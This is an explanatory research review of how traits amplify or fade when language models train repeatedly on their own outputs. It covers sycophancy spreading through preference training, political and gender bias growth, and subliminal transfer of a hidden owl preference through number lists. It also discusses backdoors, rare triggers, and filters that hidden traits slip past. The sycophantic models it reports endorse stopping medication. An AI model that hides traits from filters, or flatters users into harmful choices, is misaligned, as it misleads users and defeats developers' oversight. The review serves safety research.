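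Under carry-over, a trait that is more common than in the original model grows for any positive $m$. Under restart, it grows only if $m$ is greater than 1, meaning that a single round of training has to produce a model that shows the trait more often than the model it learns from. For example, suppose the original model shows the trait in 5% of its answers, the seed model shows it in 10%, and $m$ is 0.5.

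| Round | Carry-over | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 2 | 22% | 6% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 5% |
| 5 | 94% | 5% |

This is selection as described by the earlier odds equation, except that the advantage increases as the trait spreads. An ordinary filter can favor a trait only if it detects the trait or something correlated with it, whereas the comparison with the original model favors every systematic difference, including one that is at first too small for a judge to detect. The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts growth under restart if training is strong enough, but when Roe and colleagues raised the learning rate in the restarted version, they saw little amplification and mostly incoherent models.

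In one variant, the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model. Traits still grew reliably, even though successive models can differ very little. Under the simplified formula, each step on a logarithmic scale would be $m$ times the previous one, so growth would eventually level off if $m$ were below 1.

### Independent evidence on preference training

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same mechanism in a single round. They measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. Before DPO, the open model OLMo-3-7B did so about 12% of the time. DPO raised this to 35% when the preferred answers came from a large, sycophantic Qwen3 model and the rejected answers came from a much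 smaller, less sycophantic one. When the preferred and rejected labels were swapped, DPO lowered the rate to 0.6%.

Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. A model trained on pairs therefore learns largely from the difference between the two sources. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that this effect can also be useful. Pairs in which even the preferred answers came from weak models improved a stronger model about as much as a standard dataset with much better answers.

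Repeated preference training can also magnify a trait when a separate scorer chooses the preferred answers. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a scoring model biased toward certain formats labeled new answers from a Llama-3 model in each round. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the Llama-3 model's format bias was about as strong as that of a model trained once on 60,000 fixed pairs, and later rounds strengthened it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes another way errors can build up. Each round of repeated DPO usually measures change against the previous round's model, so a bias from one round becomes part of the next round's starting point.

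Roe and colleagues worry most about developers who repeatedly update a model on user feedback, since users may prefer agreeable answers. The trait can grow even if users don't reward it directly. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic questions with hints from a user, rewarding only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following hints had often accompanied correct answers, so training reinforced both.

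### Political and gender bias

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning steadily amplified bias in GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the whole set by continuing each article from successive 64-token blocks of the real text, and the next generation trained on the result.

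A classifier labeled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced real articles. The share then rose to 67.6% in the sixth synthetic generation and stabilized. Centrist articles stayed at roughly 35%, so by then almost none were left-leaning.

Several differences could explain why this bias grew while most of Roe's traits did not. GPT-2 already leaned right, whereas Roe's team had to plant traits that the original models seldom showed. Each restart then pulled Roe's models back toward their original behavior, and Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they restarted theirs. Wang's team also used deterministic generation, an extreme form of low-temperature sampling in which the model always picks a most likely continuation, so a slight preference for one slant could win almost every time. They didn't repeat the loop with ordinary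 sampling, so the effect of this choice is unknown.

Adding real data helped in one setup but not in another. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, 41.9% of the tenth generation's articles leaned right. Accumulating all earlier data gave a similar share, 42.7%. But when the loop began with only centrist articles, the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2% with the same 10% of real data. The real articles in that setup were one-sided, so they reinforced the pattern, much as a poisoned original dataset would preserve a backdoor.

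A newer experiment compares restart and carry-over directly. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on professional biographies, then on five generations of biographies it wrote itself. They measured the gap between how well it recognized men's and women's professions from real biographies, with a higher score meaning a larger gap.

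| Setup | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over, continuing real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Restart, continuing real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Carry-over, imitating real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restart, imitating real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in every setup at first. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that it grows more strongly under carry-over, and their results for continued openings support this. But when the model imitated complete examples, the gap under carry-over rose and then fell almost to its starting level, while the gap under restart ended higher. When the model continued real openings under restart, nearly all of the increase came in the first generation, which is closer to idempotence than to a self-reinforcing bias.

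### Coherence as a safeguard

When traits grew in Roe's experiments, the models' text usually got worse. One optimistic model eventually wrote only strings of clover and sparkle emojis. Hopeless Llama models repeated apologies, and hopeless Qwen models repeated single tokens or echoed the prompt. Misaligned documents became short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is a natural deterrent, because a model with a strongly amplified trait becomes less useful.

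The argument holds only if the damage is visible before the trait does harm, and in the DPO experiments it often wasn't. Bliss rose strongly and misanthropy moderately with little loss in the coherence score, although sentences became shorter. In one group of DPO runs, the researchers estimated how many plausible next tokens the models had to choose from. This number rose along with the trait, whereas it falls when a model collapses into repetition. It dropped sharply in only three runs, all with large datasets and weak limits on how much training could change the model, and the models in those runs became incoherent.

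Sycophancy could grow without an obvious loss of fluency, even in ordinary fine-tuning. The amplified models fell into formulaic praise, but their answers still read fluently while endorsing plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A developer who screened for broken text might keep those answers.

The bias experiments also distinguish growing bias from declining text quality. GPT-2's articles were largely incoherent by the tenth generation of the basic loop, yet their perplexity kept falling, which would normally suggest better text. In the centrist setup, 10% real data protected text quality while the bias still grew. Wang and colleagues looked for neurons whose weights changed along with bias or quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked bias, 1,033 tracked quality, and 389 tracked both. About 364 would track both by chance, so the analysis gives no sign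 that the two changes share a cause.

Bias can grow before a model's general quality drops. In the gender experiment, the first restarted generation that continued real openings had a clearly larger gap than the model before it, but the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Under carry-over, MMLU accuracy later fell from 42% to 32% with continued openings and to 25% with imitated examples. Random guessing would also score 25%, since each question has four options.

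Average coherence would be an even worse warning sign for a backdoor, because a backdoor affects too few prompts to change the average much and may produce fluent text anyway.

### Traits without a trigger

Roe and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that gave each trait room to appear. This makes amplification more likely and ensures that a seeded model produces many examples of the trait for its successor to train on. A backdoor may produce none if its trigger is rare. If a trigger appears in 0.1% of prompts, a sample of 40 contains no trigger 96% of the time, so even a strong backdoor would normally vanish in the first generation of the restarted chat loop. The finding that larger samples keep a trait steady therefore can't be applied to a backdoor without counting the triggered examples.

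Even the narrowest of the seven traits, pessimism about NVIDIA, was measured broadly. The test prompts asked about matters such as buying a house or planning a road trip, and the judge scored the answers for general caution. Roe and colleagues considered pessimism about one company's stock too specific to plausibly survive many generations, but they never measured whether it did. This narrow belief is the closest thing in the study to a triggered behavior, because it matters only when someone asks about NVIDIA.

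When repeated DPO includes no triggered prompts, its pairs never compare poisoned and normal answers, so the labels don't directly favor the backdoor. But sycophantic agreement is also conditional, since it appears only after a user objects, and it still spread through data with almost no examples of that situation. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in which the user made a factual correction, 0.004% of the dataset, and none showed the behavior. Giving in to an objection is probably tied to a model's general manner, which ordinary answers can convey. An arbitrary string of characters has no such connection, and nobody has tested whether repeated preference training would strengthen a response to one.

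## A hidden preference followed through ten generations

The mystical or sycophantic traits in repeated fine-tuning were visible in the training text, so a good enough filter could have removed them. A trait can also pass through text that never mentions it, as when a model picked up a habit of answering in German from lists of numbers. This effect is called subliminal learning.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded the answers that broke the numbers-only format and trained a student on the rest, and the student developed the same preference. The trait also passed through computer code and written reasoning. The transfer usually worked only if teacher and student shared the same base model, such as GPT-4.1. The traits were simple, such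 as favorite animals and trees, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper.

Cloud's team tested a single round. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed an owl preference for ten.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud's team proved that, on any data the teacher produces, one small enough step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher. A simplified version of the argument starts with a student whose weights are $\theta_0$ and a teacher whose weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. On whatever inputs the student trains on, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the first step is $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The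 overlap of this step with the direction of the teacher is

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the inputs are about. So if part of $\Delta$ encodes a preference for owls, a student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers can pick up some of that preference. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did.

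The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. A student with the same starting weights was then trained to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never trained on images of digits, yet it recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

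Imitation also pushed the student slightly toward better digit recognition on about 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed direction that can be added to a model's activations (the internal values it computes while reading and writing). An instruction to love cats shifts the activations along such a direction, and a student trained on the numbers the instructed model generates learns a similar shift. If adding an animal's vector to the original model didn't change its answers, students didn't pick up the preference for that animal.

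The vector may also explain why the models must share a base, because it affects the choice of numbers in ways specific to each model. When the team added an OLMo-3 model's vectors to its own activations, the model became worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen model with the same trait.

### Ten generations of numbers

Vo and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short answers about owls. They then asked the teacher 30,000 times to continue a number sequence, and filtered out answers that contained anything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, and that copy wrote the sequences for the next generation. Only the teachers trained on text about owls, so later generations could get the preference only from the numbers.

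The team ran three such lineages to the tenth generation. As a control, they ran another lineage for two generations without planting a preference. In a further lineage, the teacher usually wrote text instead of numbers, so only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter, and its students showed no clear sign of the preference.

A keyword screen measured the preference by counting how many answers to 20 new questions, each asking for a choice of animal, contained the word "owl" or a close variant. A human annotator checked 340 answers without seeing the screen's results and agreed with the screen on every one.

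The second measure, an activation probe, shows how far a model has moved internally toward the owl-loving teachers:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{average}_q\; v \cdot \left(h_{\text{model}}(q) - h_{\text{original}}(q)\right)$$

Here $h(q)$ is the set of activations in one layer at the end of question $q$, and $v$ is the average direction from the original model to the teachers, scaled to length one. For each lineage, the researchers built $v$ from the other two lineages' teachers, so the direction did not depend on the lineage being scored. The table gives each student's score as a share of its own teacher's, measured at layer 24 of 28.

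| Lineage | Owl answers, generation 1 | Owl answers, generation 10 | Probe, generation 1 | Probe, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53% | 20% | 73% | 58% |
| Second | 58% | 18% | 80% | 58% |
| Third | 55% | 25% | 71% | 56% |
| Combined | 55.6% | 21.1% | 75% | 57.5% |

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, while the original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. After ten rounds, the preference had therefore weakened a lot but was still easy to detect.

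In the first step, the rate of owl answers fell to 55.6% of the teacher's. That step differed from the others because the teacher had learned from text about owls, while its student learned from numbers. Later generations kept about 90% of the previous generation's rate on average. A forecast based on the first step alone would have put the rate at about 0.3% by the tenth generation, which is far too low.

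These rates may not apply to other teachers, because the team chose the second and third lineages for having a large share of answers that passed the filter. Eight teachers whose training differed only in the random seed all named the owl every time, but the share of their answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

### Slow decay or a floor

The probe score fell more and more slowly. It closely followed a power law, in which the score in generation $k$ is proportional to

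$$k^{-0.11}$$

The formula, fitted to the first seven generations, predicted scores of 58.9%, 58.2% and 57.5% for the next three. The measured scores were 58.7%, 58.3% and 57.5%. According to the formula, the score falls by about 7% of its value each time the number of generations doubles. It would still be 51% at generation 30 and 45% at generation 100. It would eventually approach zero, but it would take more than 5,000 generations to fall to half its tenth-generation value.

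The owl answers are too noisy to show which kind of curve they follow. Vo and colleagues fitted two, one that loses a constant share each generation and one that levels off at a floor of 23%:

$$0.57 \times 0.91^{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.23 + 0.44 \times 0.73^{k}$$

| Generation | Constant loss | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% |
| 10 | 22% | 25% |
| 20 | 9% | 23% |
| 30 | 3% | 23% |

The two curves differ by only about three percentage points at generation 10, where each lineage's rate is based on 60 answers. By generation 30, one curve predicts that the preference will have almost disappeared, while the other predicts that it will have settled at a stable fixed point. A standard statistical comparison slightly favors the curve with the fixed point. The researchers still treat that result as a hypothesis, because each generation depends on the one before and they had selected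 two of the three lineages.

### A preference that depends on the system prompt

Every generation trained and generated its numbers with Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model it is Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers removed this prompt before testing, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their probe scores stayed positive on all 20 questions in every lineage.

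| System prompt during the test | Owl answers, generation 10 | Probe score relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen prompt | 38 of 180 | 100% |
| None | 0 of 180 | 30% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 3 of 180 | 67% |

The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers without the system prompt, so the screen could detect their preference. The students depended on the prompt from the first generation, mentioning owls in only 2 of 180 answers without it.

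Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the same dependence in single rounds of training. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. In the best setting, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with the Qwen system prompt. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching off the learned changes only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

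A positive probe score doesn't prove that a preference for owls is present. The lineage with only 444 usable answers also had positive scores under the default prompt, at 15% to 18% of its teacher's level, though its scores were close to zero without the system prompt. Vo and colleagues therefore tested whether what the students had learned could produce the behavior.

They averaged the difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, with the default prompt present, and added this vector to the original model's activations as it wrote each token. At the strongest setting they report, the vector was 93% as large as the activations it changed. The original model then mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers with the default prompt and 18.9% without it. Vectors from the two control lineages produced no owl answers.

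So the students had learned something that can produce owl answers without the system prompt, although they themselves gave none. The test is weaker evidence about what remains active in a student when the prompt is missing, because the vector came from students with the prompt present, and their shift toward the teachers was only about 30% as large without it. The test also doesn't prove that the students rely on this vector when they do mention owls.

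A behavior that scores zero may still be present, as with the backdoors that returned after pirate training. Building the probe requires the teachers, so it would be little help to a developer looking for an unknown trait. The steering test needs only the student and the original model.

### Compared with a rare trigger

The system prompt acts much like a trigger. Apart from the five-generation attack series by Liang and colleagues, this experiment is the closest multi-generation evidence on a triggered behavior. But nobody planted the link between the prompt and the owls, and the prompt appeared in every training example, which corresponds to a trigger frequency of 100%.

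A rare context would leave far fewer examples to learn from, and the preference needed many. The team trained new first-generation students on smaller random samples of one teacher's number sequences:

| Number sequences | Owl answers |
|---|---|
| 1,857 | 1.7% |
| 4,467 | 15.0% |
| Full datasets, about 20,000 to 29,000 | 53% to 58% |

In a separate test with different questions, 444 sequences gave a rate of 3.9%, not clearly above the original model's 2.5%. Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). If the relevant system prompt appeared in 1% of 30,000 examples, only 300 would carry the preference, which is probably too few to pass it on even once.

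However, in their German-answering experiments, Clarke and colleagues got some transfer from 500 lists after adding 100,000 clean lists for other users. Mixing contexts might likewise reduce the number of examples needed to transfer the owl preference, and it would model a backdoor more closely. No experiment has followed such a mixture through several generations.

### What a filter lets through

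The format filter removed all words but still let the preference through. However, two teachers with larger adapters passed on almost none of it. Owls appeared in 72% and 83% of their sampled number answers, so the filter removed most of their output. Owls then appeared in 0% and 1.7% of their students' answers. The smaller datasets don't fully explain these low rates. When a student with the standard adapter trained on the 4,467 sequences left from one of these teachers, owls appeared in 1 of 60 answers. The same number of sequences from a standard teacher gave 15.0%. The surviving sequences therefore seem to have carried less of the preference.

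A stricter filter could also target patterns in the numbers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested this by preventing teachers from writing certain characters. The teachers were small Qwen and Llama models told to love an animal or feel an emotion. They continued lists in six formats without words, such as numbers, punctuation and short lines of code. Kim and Choi found the character a teacher overused most in a particular position, banned it there, and repeated the process.

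In one run, a slug-loving teacher overused 8 as the second digit. After a ban, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after another ban, 8 as the third digit. A new overused character appeared after the first ban in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format. None appeared in 24 runs with neutral instructions. When the researchers banned all digits, a snail-loving teacher wrote "Snail" instead. When they banned that name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote words such as "snill".

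The bans still reduced what students learned. In a comparison of raven-loving and snail-loving teachers, students kept 64% of the usual transfer after a ban on four features and 26% after a ban on fourteen. Visible differences between the teachers did not reliably predict how much transfer fell. Under the wider ban, the difference in their character frequencies was still 81% of its original size. In another test, removing the difference between the teachers' average first digits caused no detectable reduction in transfer.

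These results don't carry over directly to the owl lineages. The bans acted while the teacher was writing, so it could still produce a different character, whereas an ordinary filter can only discard finished answers. Kim and Choi also found no overused characters in teachers that had acquired the trait through fine-tuning, as the owl teachers had. With the digits banned, Kim and Choi's fine-tuned teachers wrote the animal's name, and banning the name's first fragment as well ended the measurable leak. Kim and Choi tested students for only one round.

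A developer who doesn't know the trait cannot target it in this way. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that all existing defenses have this weakness. They propose fine-tuning the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The skills learned should differ between datasets, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, so the most consistent change is the most likely sign of the trait. They report that this method identified animal preferences without labels and could suppress them with little loss of performance. It might miss a rare backdoor, because datasets without the trigger may not carry the backdoor consistently.

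### The dispute over low-rank training

Vo and colleagues trained the models in their ten-generation lineages with rank-16 LoRA adapters. The rank limits how complex the change to the weights can be. Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning in language models depends on such low-rank training. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, a preference for wolves passed on under the Qwen prompt appeared in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

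Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found that preferences passed to students only under low-rank training. But they interpret this as part of the mechanism, since students with all their weights trained could still learn a steering vector, though more weakly and less consistently. They found no transfer with plain gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to every weight, and suggest that transfer needs an optimizer such as Adam that adjusts the size of each weight's updates.

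In the character-banning experiments, plain gradient descent updated all of the students' weights, and a trace of the preference still passed to them. The odds of choosing the raven over the snail differed by only about 2% to 4% between students of the two teachers, too little to notice in ordinary answers. Full training may weaken the effect without removing it. Cloud's team found strong transfer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models, so those results can't show whether full training weakens the effect.

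The multi-generation result therefore covers one strong, harmless preference in one model trained with small adapters. A loop that trains all the weights could lose the preference in its first generation. The preference also decayed in a setup that restarted every generation. Vo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment without restarts under continual preference training, where Roe and colleagues saw visible traits grow.
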